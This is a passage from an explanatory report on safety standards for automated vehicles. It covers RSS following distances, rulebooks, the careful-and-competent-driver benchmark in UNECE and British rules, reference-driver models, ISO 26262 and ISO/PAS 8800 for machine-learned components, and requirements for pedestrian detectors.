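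If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 40.3 metres and the minimum distance to 36.3 metres. The required gap is 20 metres shorter, although the rule, the speeds and the front car are the same. What "do not hit the car in front" requires therefore depends on the parameters, so whoever chooses them decides how cautious the car is.

If the developers assume braking of 6 m/s², the car keeps a distance of 36.3 metres. If it then manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, in the case above it would hit the stationary front car at about 46 km/h, even though its distance had satisfied the formula. A more cautious value increases the distance to 56.5 metres, but that leaves a gap of 2.8 seconds, which other drivers may keep moving into.

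Once the parameters are fixed, a computer can check at every moment whether the car is keeping its distance. Engineers can also try to prove that the car will never cause a rear-end collision if everyone stays within the assumptions. The fourth rule needs further assumptions, such as how fast a child might run out from behind a bus.

Critics cited by Sogokon and colleagues also object that RSS concentrates on whether the automated car causes an accident, when the aim should be to avoid accidents altogether. The fifth rule partly answers this by requiring the car to prevent an accident whoever is at fault, but only if it can do so without causing another. Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because its rules do not come from national law. A car could therefore satisfy RSS and still break a traffic rule.

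The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, sets out a minimum set of assumptions about motion that safety models for automated driving, such as RSS, have to consider. According to Salem and colleagues, the standard leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers. It also does not settle how the assumptions should depend on the operational design domain (ODD) or the intended behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore consider the same kinds of assumption but choose different values, so that their vehicles keep different distances. One way to choose the values is to ask what a careful human driver would do, which the next section examines.

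### Ranking rules that conflict

Precise rules can still conflict. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, the centre line is solid and the oncoming lane is empty. The car can obey the line and wait, perhaps for a long time, or cross it and pass the van. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers might allow the car to cross the line if its own lane is blocked and the next one is free. They could justify this under a German provision on necessity, but a court might later have to decide whether the justification holds.

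Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks* for such conflicts. A rulebook ranks rules by importance and measures how badly a plan violates each one. The car compares its possible plans on the most important rule first and uses a lower rule only to choose between plans that do equally well on the rules above it. Developers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other.

The table applies this idea to the van, with invented numbers. The first rule forbids collisions, and all three plans satisfy it. The second requires a 1-metre gap from the van, the third forbids crossing the solid line, and the fourth forbids delays of more than 30 seconds.

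| Plan | Shortfall in gap | Distance over the line | Excess delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | 90 seconds |
| Pass with a wide gap | 0 | 1.2 m | 0 |
| Pass with a narrow gap | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 0 |

The car waits if the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against delay, and passes with a wide gap if the ranking is reversed. It does not choose the narrow gap under either ranking, because that would break the more important rule about distance from the van. A reviewer can check these choices before the car drives and see which ranking produced the decision.

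Developers still have to choose the ranking and the measures. If avoiding delay always ranks above not crossing the line, the car may also cross it to overtake a queue at a long red light. They would then need a separate ranking for queues, or a rule that distinguishes a parked van from one waiting in traffic. Later work introduced rulebooks that change with the situation. Salem and colleagues point out that choosing the right rulebook still depends on assumptions about the context, which developers should document during design.

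With a rulebook, a reviewer of Waymo's school-bus conflict could have seen whether the engineers had ranked staying stopped above clearing the way. But plans are scored only against the rules that have been written. If no rule covers the possibility that the van's driver steps into the road, a plan to pass the van fast scores as well as a plan to pass it slowly.

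## Can a careful human driver serve as the standard?

Instead of listing rules, a regulator can require an automated driving system (ADS) to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. This standard covers situations that nobody anticipated, because an assessor can always ask what such a driver would have done.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for Level 3 lane-keeping systems on motorways, combines the careful-driver standard with explicit rules. It sets minimum following distances, such as 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. For conditions the regulation does not specify, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver could".

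ISO defines unreasonable risk in terms of societal moral concepts, whereas the UNECE regulation defines it as risk that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UNECE definition is easier to apply, provided that we can specify how a careful person drives.

### The rules of 2026

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving in general on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both apply from Level 3 upwards.

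The UN Regulation requires, "as a general concept", that an ADS be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) quotes this sentence from the draft published before the vote. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the Global Technical Regulation sets no single performance threshold. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They also need an audited safety management system and must monitor their vehicles in service (UN News, 2026).

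Neither instrument binds manufacturers everywhere yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July 2026 of the UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Under the other agreement, a country is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own law. It may decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

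Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which received royal assent on 20 May 2024, requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In writing it, ministers must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads than Britain would have without automated vehicles. They must pay particular regard to the statement when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

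The draft of June 2026 chooses "equivalent". Under its ten principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control at all times, including during unexpected events
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave in ways that other road users can predict
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
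7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with emergency services and follow their instructions
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Most of these describe conduct that an examiner could observe. The sixth partly describes an outcome for the whole fleet, and resembles the limits on harm to particular groups that Koopman and Widen proposed. The tenth also covers the reference driver, in that any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

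The statement has no legal force yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Parliament must approve the final version, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The trade body expects a further consultation, on the rest of the regulatory framework, around the turn of the year.

NHTSA wants something more like a test with known pass marks. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, announced guidance in March 2026 on minimum performance in "AV competencies". By July, after the Waymo incidents, the agency was planning requirements and tests for "behavioral competencies". Morrison told Stillman that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The agency intends to ask for public comment first and to finish the requirements before the end of President Trump's term.

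China's mandatory standard for autonomous driving systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Level 3 vehicles must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. China Daily mentions no requirement to compare the system with a human driver. The full standard may still contain one, since China's delegate told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detail, according to the meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

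### From a phrase to a test

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of "competent and careful" for the new UN rules. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept. They could examine the vehicle's behaviour, compare it with a reference driver or do both, and the proposal does not favour any approach. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement using different reference drivers.

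The behavioural approach resembles a driving test. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval authority have adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, starting with commercial pilot projects. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This definition is unusually concrete and sets a standard well above the average driver, but RDW still has to decide which parts of an examiner's judgement to apply to a machine.

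A reference driver is a simulated human driver. UNECE's Regulation 157 includes two of them as guidance for deciding which collisions a system has to avoid. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, the situation counts as preventable and the system should avoid the collision too. Otherwise the situation counts as unpreventable. The models cover three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Both drivers can respond only by braking.

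| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response begins | When the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | When the positions and speeds of the two cars indicate a risk of collision |
| Time before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Strongest braking | 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² |
| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to full force | At 12.65 m/s³, so about 0.5 s to full force |
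| Condition for braking | Less than 2 s to a collision at current speeds | None beyond the risk itself, but milder risks get gentler braking, up to 4 m/s² |

Suppose the automated car is driving at 60 km/h on a busy motorway and a car in the next lane is doing 24 km/h. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The slower car starts in the middle of its lane and moves sideways towards the automated car's lane at a steady 1 metre per second. The gap is 25 metres when the slower car reaches the 0.375-metre threshold. Model 1 responds like this:

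1. It needs 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds before it brakes. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in that time, to 13.5 metres.
2. At the current speeds the cars would touch in 1.35 seconds, which is under the 2-second limit, so the simulated driver brakes.
3. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds. By the time the two speeds match, the gap has shrunk by another 9.5 metres, and 4 metres are left.

The collision is preventable, so the system should avoid it. Model 1 needs 21 metres in all, 11.5 before it starts braking and 9.5 while braking. If the gap at the threshold is only 18 metres, it starts braking with 6.5 metres left and hits the other car at a closing speed of about 24 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable.

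Under Model 2, by contrast, the driver narrowly avoids the collision in the 18-metre case. This driver responds as soon as the other car starts to move across, when the gap is still 21.75 metres, instead of waiting for the threshold. After 0.75 seconds, 14.25 metres are left. Braking at 4 m/s² would use about 14.1 metres, and the model brakes harder as the risk rises. Whether the system should have avoided this crash therefore depends on which model of a careful driver the assessor uses.

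### How careful are the simulated drivers?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with people in real cut-ins. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. For each, they reconstructed the movements of the two cars and replaced the human driver's braking with a model's response.

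Model 1 braked later than the person in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, with a median delay of half a second. It crashed in three events in which the human drivers did not. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model's fixed 1.15 seconds did not account for that. Model 2 never crashed. It braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 events, and the median across all 38 was 0.7 seconds earlier. It once braked for a car still two lanes away.

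The sample somewhat favours the human drivers, because in a near-crash the driver has by definition avoided the crash. The effect is probably small, since crashes made up less than 0.5% of the original pool of events. The sample is also biased the other way, because two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers, or worse, than to careful ones. A careful driver should therefore brake earlier than these drivers did, which makes Model 1's delay look worse. The study covered only cut-ins in which an undistracted driver braked rather than swerved.

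If the reference driver reacts too slowly, a system could pass even though it crashes where a careful person would not. A reference driver who brakes at every small drift by another car can make the test too strict, requiring the system to avoid crashes that no human could have avoided. Olleja and colleagues recommend models that account for urgency, for example through the other car's sideways speed.

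Waymo's NIEON model simulates a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, hence the name. The simulated driver starts with an expectation, such as that the other car will stay in its lane, and reacts once enough evidence has built up against it. Reaction time therefore varies, and the driver responds sooner to a sharp swerve than to a slow drift because the swerve contradicts the expectation sooner. Waymo runs its software and NIEON through the same reconstructed conflicts and compares the outcomes.

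That addresses the weakness that caused Model 1's three crashes. But NIEON describes how an attentive person reacts once a conflict has begun, and careful driving also includes slowing down before one begins. NIEON is also a benchmark that a developer made for its own cars. The Department for Transport, presumably referring to NIEON, mentions one operator's comparison with an "ideal human driver" and says this may resemble a careful and competent driver "under some definitions".

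### Why use a person as the yardstick?

Comparing an ADS with a careful human driver includes expectations that nobody has stated. A specification might omit the child hidden behind a bus or the officer who goes out of view after signalling a car to stop, but most people know roughly what a careful driver would do in either case. In Poddey and colleagues' terms, the comparison refers directly to the aimed purpose, whereas a rule can refer only to what someone has expressed. The comparison also adapts to change: if a new kind of vehicle appears in cycle lanes, careful drivers will learn to deal with it, and the standard will then require the same of an ADS without an amendment.

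Courts already judge human drivers by this standard. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver". The law does not list every careless act, and judges and juries have applied such tests to many situations that no legislator foresaw.

Koopman and Widen argue that the law should hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care towards other road users as a human driver. If it drives in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer should be liable. An injured pedestrian would then have to show that the car drove badly, for example that it went too fast past a parked bus. Without such a duty, she may have to prove that the product was defective, which can mean paying experts to find a fault in software that even its developers struggle to interpret. Koopman and Widen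 also reject the defence that the fleet is safer than human drivers on average, because a person with a clean record is still liable for a crash they cause negligently.

This argument is persuasive for compensation after a crash but weaker as guidance for design, because an engineer can infer from a duty of care that the car must not pass the bus too fast, but not what speed is too fast.

### Objections to the standard

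Developers need to know before release whether their car will pass, and they cannot work that out from the word "careful". In six workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport, participants moderately supported the careful-driver standard but often found its wording ambiguous. The usual response is to break the standard down into behaviours, models and guidance. This works, but each step replaces a judgement with something written, such as the 0.375-metre threshold, and so again creates a gap between what people want and what is written. The general standard remains useful because a car that meets every threshold but drives carelessly still fails it.

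Hindsight can distort how people judge a crash. Someone who knows that a child ran out will find it obvious that the car should have been going slower. Courts deal with this by asking what a driver could reasonably have known at the time. Automated vehicles can supply better evidence than a driver's memory, since the new UN rules require them to record safety-relevant data. A simulated driver's responses also don't depend on the outcome, but an analyst has to choose when the simulation begins. If it starts when the child appears, a car that was doing 50 km/h can seem blameless, because even an attentive driver could not have stopped. If it starts ten seconds earlier, the analyst can also assess whether the car should have been going that fast.

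Machines also fail in ways that people rarely do. An ADS never gets tired and can brake sooner than either driver model in Regulation 157, under which systems are expected to avoid some collisions that a human could not. But the same system may brake for a road sign or drive between the cones of a closed lane. Tests built around human weaknesses, such as slow reactions, would make it look safer than it is. The Department for Transport accepts that automated vehicles may bring "different risks". In principle the careful-driver standard covers these failures, since a careful driver does not brake for a road sign, but an assessor will find them only by testing for mistakes that a human examiner would not expect.

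The narrow scope of the reference models is a harder objection to answer. Regulation 157 has models for three motorway events, none of which involves a pedestrian. A model for the crossing car would have to predict whether someone at the kerb intends to cross and set how much to slow down beside a parked bus. Developers found these judgements hard to write as rules, and they would have to write the same judgements into a simulation of a careful driver. Human examiners can fill part of the gap, but they can watch only a limited number of drives.

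### What did British respondents ask for?

Respondents have disagreed mainly about how high the standard should be. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In a 2025 call for evidence, some thought this standard too low for machines with such capabilities. Others pointed out that it is already higher than the standard of the average driver, which takes in drunk and distracted drivers. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. One respondent worried that very cautious vehicles would provoke aggressive driving by others.

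Some people wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department declined to set one, mainly because early fleets will be too small to yield statistically significant results. Workshop participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as the benchmark.

Two industry bodies have since responded to the draft itself. techUK supports the "careful and competent" level and the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets. It asks for more guidance, fair assessment, continued alignment with international rules, and principles applied "flexibly", in proportion and in context. It also wants a public guide to where the wider framework covers matters the statement leaves out, such as resilience against cyberattacks. ITS UK, the intelligent transport industry's association, calls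 the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

These requests are in tension. With an objective metric, a manufacturer knows in advance what will pass, while flexible application lets an assessor excuse a car that briefly crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room. The department could meet both requests by publishing metrics that count as evidence of careful driving but do not define it. Manufacturers would then lose some of the certainty that NHTSA has promised manufacturers in the US.

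## How do the standards treat software trained from data?

Engineers have to show that a car's software can match whichever reference driver a regulator chooses, and much of the software that interprets the road learns its task from data. ISO wrote the software development rules in Part 6 of ISO 26262 for software that people program. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained components.

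### What Part 6 presupposes

Engineers who follow Part 6 start from the safety requirements assigned to software in earlier steps. They design an architecture that divides the work among components, describe each component's behaviour in a unit design, and write the code. They verify the result of each step against the one before it, then test the units, the integrated software, and finally whether the software meets its safety requirements.

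Suppose a brake controller must ignore corrupted braking requests. The architects assign this requirement to a message-checking unit, the unit design specifies how to detect corruption, and a programmer implements it in perhaps twenty lines of code. A reviewer who doubts one of those lines can trace it back through the design and the requirement to the hazard of unwanted braking.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes Part 6 as based on the principle that developing software with enough rigour makes the remaining risk from software failures acceptably low. A higher ASIL calls for more rigour. The principle does not depend on measuring how often the software gives a wrong answer.

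### Where a trained component breaks the chain

Suppose the crossing car detects pedestrians with a neural network. The requirement "detect pedestrians" still traces up to the hazard of hitting someone, but the team cannot write a full unit design for it because nobody can list the exact conditions that make something a pedestrian. Instead, the team collects labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels, so no line of code or single weight corresponds to the requirement.

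The images cannot replace the missing design, because a training set contains only samples of the inputs that a specification covers in full. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that nobody can guarantee that these samples are representative. Even a representative set may contain few dangerous situations, because these are rare. Training does not verify the network either, since it only fits the network to the examples given. If none of the images shows a person pushing a bicycle, nobody can tell from a perfect fit how the network will classify such a person.

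Engineers will also struggle to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment after retraining, because a small change to the data can produce a network with very different weights, even if it behaves much like the old one.

### Five areas of conflict

Salay and colleagues compared machine learning with the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and found conflicts in five areas.

| Area | Conflict | Recommended change |
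|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Drivers may become complacent or lose skill although nothing malfunctions. | Include harm from such interactions in the definition of a hazard. |
| Faults | Training data, network structure and learning algorithms can contain faults that ordinary programs lack. | Require fault-detection tools designed for machine learning. |
| Training sets | Incomplete examples replace a full specification. | Where full specification is impossible, require partial specifications, data requirements and fault tolerance. |
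| Extent of learning | An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into steering, with no separate components to check. | Allow machine learning only inside individual components. |
| Required techniques | Many techniques make sense only for code. | State the purpose of a technique instead of its details. |

ISO 21448 has since covered part of the first area through foreseeable misuse, but this does not include drivers losing their skills over years of assisted driving. In the second area, the new faults still lead to a familiar failure, a wrong output for some input, so Salay and colleagues thought that the existing failure analysis still applied.

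By one count, Part 6 listed 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual units. About 40% of those 34 do not apply to a trained component. For example, a rule against reusing variable names has no equivalent in a neural network. Boundary-value testing works unchanged, and engineers can inject faults by breaking the network's links or randomly changing its weights. Among the techniques that the standard highly recommends, those that still apply directly belong mostly to the lower ASILs, so they help least with the most dangerous hazards.

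In their 2018 review, also of the 2011 edition, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods. The longer count includes the eight topics for coding guidelines, which may explain the difference. They also estimated how much of the verification and testing would still apply if the software had no specification and people could not interpret its implementation.

| Condition | Verification still applicable | Testing still applicable |
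|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an implementation nobody can interpret | 26% | 97% |

These shares give a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one and are averaged over the four ASILs. When nobody can interpret the implementation, testing is almost unaffected because a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs, but many verification methods cannot be used because they require someone to read and understand it.

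A neural pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, and the review does not score that combination. Any method that remains usable under both must also be usable under each one alone, so the share of usable methods is at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

Salay and Czarnecki propose that a team should use machine learning for a safety requirement only if the team cannot specify that requirement completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" would be implemented in programmed software with lidar or radar, while "detect pedestrians within 10 metres" could be assigned to a trained component. The trained component would need requirements on its data and the strongest partial specification the team can write. A partial specification may allow several outputs for an input, where a complete one allows exactly one. For example, "a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall" is a partial specification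 that can at least filter out some false detections. More informative conditions tend to introduce terms that also need to be specified. If the team defines a pedestrian by head, torso, arms and legs, it then has to define a leg in terms of pixels.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 fits with the older standards

ISO 21448 did not fill this gap. While it was still in preparation, Salay and Czarnecki noted that it had no software-level requirements comparable to those in Part 6. It addresses machine learning specifically in an annex section, "Implications for Machine Learning", which Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) lists among the relevant standards. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), builds on that annex. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. It also applies where ISO 21448 does not, for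 example to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers both the AI model, which is the trained network itself, and the AI system as a whole, which contains the model and any steps that prepare its input or process its output. ISO 26262 still covers the complete item and any conventional code, so a hand-written routine that resizes camera images stays under Part 6 even inside the AI system.

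### From vehicle requirements to AI requirements

Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers do it at vehicle level under the older standards and then assign safety requirements to the AI system. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, illustrates the process with stop signs. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work on the document. The process runs roughly as follows:

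1. The vehicle-level team decides how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. The team converts this into a requirement for the trained component, allowing for braking distance and for the several video frames in which each sign appears. In Hawkins's example, the component must detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames.
3. The AI team defines the range of inputs more closely and refines the requirement. It must trace each refined requirement either to something it received, such as an allocated requirement or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.
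4. The AI team reports back if the system does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it for only some of the inputs.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that ISO recommends deriving requirements from insufficiencies found in operation, so requirements can still be added after release.

The fourth step gives engineers a formal way to send a problem back up the hierarchy. If the crossing car's detector meets its requirement by day but not at dusk, the vehicle-level team can lower the car's speed, add another kind of sensor or exclude dusk from the operational design domain (ODD). Like ISO 21448's loop back to the specification, this step works only once somebody has noticed the problem.

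### A lifecycle for the data

ISO devotes Clause 11 to data. Its dataset lifecycle includes safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, divides the practical work into collection, annotation, curation and maintenance.

For the crossing car, a safety analysis might show that the detector could miss children because annotators had labelled partly hidden ones inconsistently. The team could then require that the dataset contain 5,000 images of partly hidden children and that two annotators agree on every label for them. The team would verify the dataset by checking the labels and counting the images. To validate it, they would examine whether the images resemble what the car will meet in its own town, where the parked vehicles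 may be vans rather than cars. They would maintain the dataset by adding new images as the streets change.

Dataset requirements restore some of the traceability that training removes, because a reviewer can trace a group of images back to a hazard. The requirements do not show what the network learned from those images, so the team still has to test the trained model.

### The assurance argument

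ISO says it cannot set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. Each project must therefore build its own *assurance argument*, in effect a safety case for the AI system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* describes this work as continuing throughout the system's life cycle, and Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 includes periodically re-evaluating the argument while customers are using the car.

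The example argument in ISO's draft of August 2024 contains "assurance claim points", where developers give separate reasons for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A team that assumes pedestrians face the road before crossing would have to defend that assumption at such a point. This could expose the kind of misleading argument Poddey and colleagues warn about, if the team knows it is making the assumption.

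### What ISO leaves to the developer

A developer following ISO/PAS 8800 has to get the hazard analysis and the vehicle-level safety requirements from another source. For automated driving systems, one possible source is ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on their safety. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the vehicle's accepted risk down into testable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that Level 3 systems lack this breakdown. Hawkins's example shows that it is difficult even for a stop sign, because the team needs assumptions about speed, brakes, road conditions and how the planning software combines several frames. For pedestrians, the team would also need to estimate how often a missed detection leads to a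 collision, which depends partly on how people react to the car.

The developer also has to work out the details for each kind of model. ISO states that the document focuses on machine learning but not on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. The document lists typical performance metrics, and in June 2026 the responsible working group began further reports on evaluation metrics (DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026)) and worked examples (DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026)).

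ISO also plans a series of full standards on the subject. It registered the first two parts, one for definitions and one for general requirements, on 7 October 2026. According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), the general requirements will apply to any AI technology, and later parts can refine them for machine learning.

### Published text and forecasts for the next Part 6

Skoglund and colleagues find no specific guidance on AI safety in the current ISO 26262. The published adaptation of Part 6 is in ISO/PAS 8800, where Annex C analyses the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning. In the August 2024 draft, this annex has separate sections on system development (Part 4) and software (Part 6). Another annex is about identifying software units inside neural networks, which is relevant to Salay and colleagues' objection that end-to-end networks have none. Both annexes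 are informative, so they offer guidance but set no requirements.

Public descriptions of the third edition of Part 6 are mostly forecasts. In January 2024 the consultant UL predicted that the edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration and add guidelines for handling training data. Work on the edition had only just started, according to *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024), a presentation by the head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA. Ward treated how to keep ISO 26262 aligned with ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 as an open question. The committee may since have decided to leave more of machine learning to the ISO 8800 series than UL expected.

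### Is an adapted process enough?

Skoglund and colleagues' case study supports adapting the existing process. A trained component estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in extreme cases heats itself uncontrollably. The engineers add a simple non-AI monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates, and they can develop it under ISO 26262 as usual. The trained component must still meet some safety requirements, because a monitor can take over all of them only if it can intervene in every kind of failure.

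Rueß and Burton think that AI systems in open environments no longer satisfy the assumptions of traditional safety engineering. It relies on a human fallback, predictable behaviour that engineers can test, a well-defined context and a complete specification before operation. They argue that developers should instead identify the uncertainties in the data, the model and the surroundings, and reduce them to acceptable levels. They describe their proposal as sketchy and speculative in places and say that many of its claims still need support.

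They also distinguish difficulties caused by the task from those caused by the learning technique, which helps explain why the battery example is so favourable. Charge is a physical quantity, so engineers know what a correct estimate is even if they cannot interpret the network. A pedestrian detector's task is itself hard to specify, so a hand-written detector would have the same problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* likewise reports that its statistical methods mostly work for both trained and conventional software.

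A monitor would only partly protect against the pedestrian detector's misses. Salay and Czarnecki suggest running a programmed object detector alongside the trained pedestrian detector, so that the car avoids any object in its path, person or not. This could save someone on the crossing whom the trained detector had missed. It would not help the car give way to someone at the kerb, who is not yet in its path. Braking for every object beside the road would not solve this, because the car would also stop for lamp posts.

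The network therefore still has a safety requirement that no simple monitor can take over. To show that the network meets it, developers need evidence of how often it fails, under which conditions, and that the test data represent real driving conditions. A rigorous process makes that evidence more trustworthy but cannot replace it. An adapted Part 6 may be enough for the battery estimator if the monitor and tests cover the estimator's dangerous failures. The pedestrian detector also needs an argument about uncertainty, and Part 6 still applies to the conventional code around it.

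## How are requirements written for a trained model?

The requirement "detect pedestrians" is too vague to train or test a network against. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* gives the definition of a pedestrian as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. Developers still need requirements, which they can get from image-labelling instructions, properties that every correct output must have, experiments on human sight, and rules about what the data must contain.

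### What "detect pedestrians" leaves open

If the engineers of the crossing car pass this requirement to the team that trains its detector, the team first has to decide who counts as a pedestrian. Wheelchair users should count, but if the training images label them as "other", the network learns not to report them as pedestrians. A carried child doesn't change whether the car should stop, but it does affect the test results, because a detector that finds only the parent has missed one of two people if the child is counted separately. The car should not brake for a figure on a poster, but in a single image the figure can look much like a person.

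The team also has to specify a detection distance. With the brakes in the earlier examples, the car takes 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so detecting a person at 15 metres is too late. At 200 metres, a child may fill only a few pixels, and the camera may be unable to meet the requirement. The team faces a similar problem with occlusion. If the requirement covers only people who are at least half visible, it leaves out many children stepping out between parked cars.

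Finally, the team has to specify how often the detector may fail, limiting repeated misses of the same person as well as the average miss rate. Suppose the detector must find pedestrians in 95% of the video frames they appear in. It could meet this requirement by missing each person in one frame out of 20, which is almost harmless, since at ten frames a second and 50 km/h the car moves only 1.4 metres between frames. It could also meet it by finding 95 out of 100 people in every frame and never finding the other five. Successive frames look alike, so a detector that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss them in the next.

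### Labelling instructions as definitions

People settle much of this when they label the images. An annotator typically follows written instructions to draw a box around each pedestrian and assign a class. If the instruction is "label every person on foot", some annotators will leave out the wheelchair user. The network then learns from those labels, and testers usually score it against labels made under the same instructions, so the test will not reveal the mistake.

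*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) and *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) report on the same group interviews with 19 practitioners in the Swedish car industry, who came from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. One interviewee described labelling whether another vehicle is in the car's own lane. During a lane change it is unclear which lane that is, and annotators were confused about how to label everything around the car. Heyn and colleagues found that the most critical difficulties in specifying annotations were inconsistent manual labelling and missing guidelines for the process.

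More recent interviews suggest that these problems persist. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) lists ambiguity, edge cases, changing requirements, inconsistencies and limited resources as the main challenges. According to *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), information also gets lost between companies. A carmaker may define requirements without sharing them directly with its suppliers, and annotators often do not know what the labels are for.

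Knowing what the labels are for helps annotators because no instruction covers every image. An annotator who knows that the labels will train an emergency braking system can guess that the wheelchair user belongs with the pedestrians and the poster does not. Someone who knows only the class names has less information for making that decision. Reviewers will not catch all the errors either, since one participant in the study said that manually reviewing so much data is not economically viable.

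### Partial specifications

A partial specification, such as the 8-foot limit on a pedestrian's height in the previous section, is a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy. It applies to every image the car will ever process, not only to the finite number in the training set.

Salay and Czarnecki describe four uses, which for the crossing car might look like this:

- Before training, the team searches the labels for "pedestrians" taller than 8 feet and corrects them.
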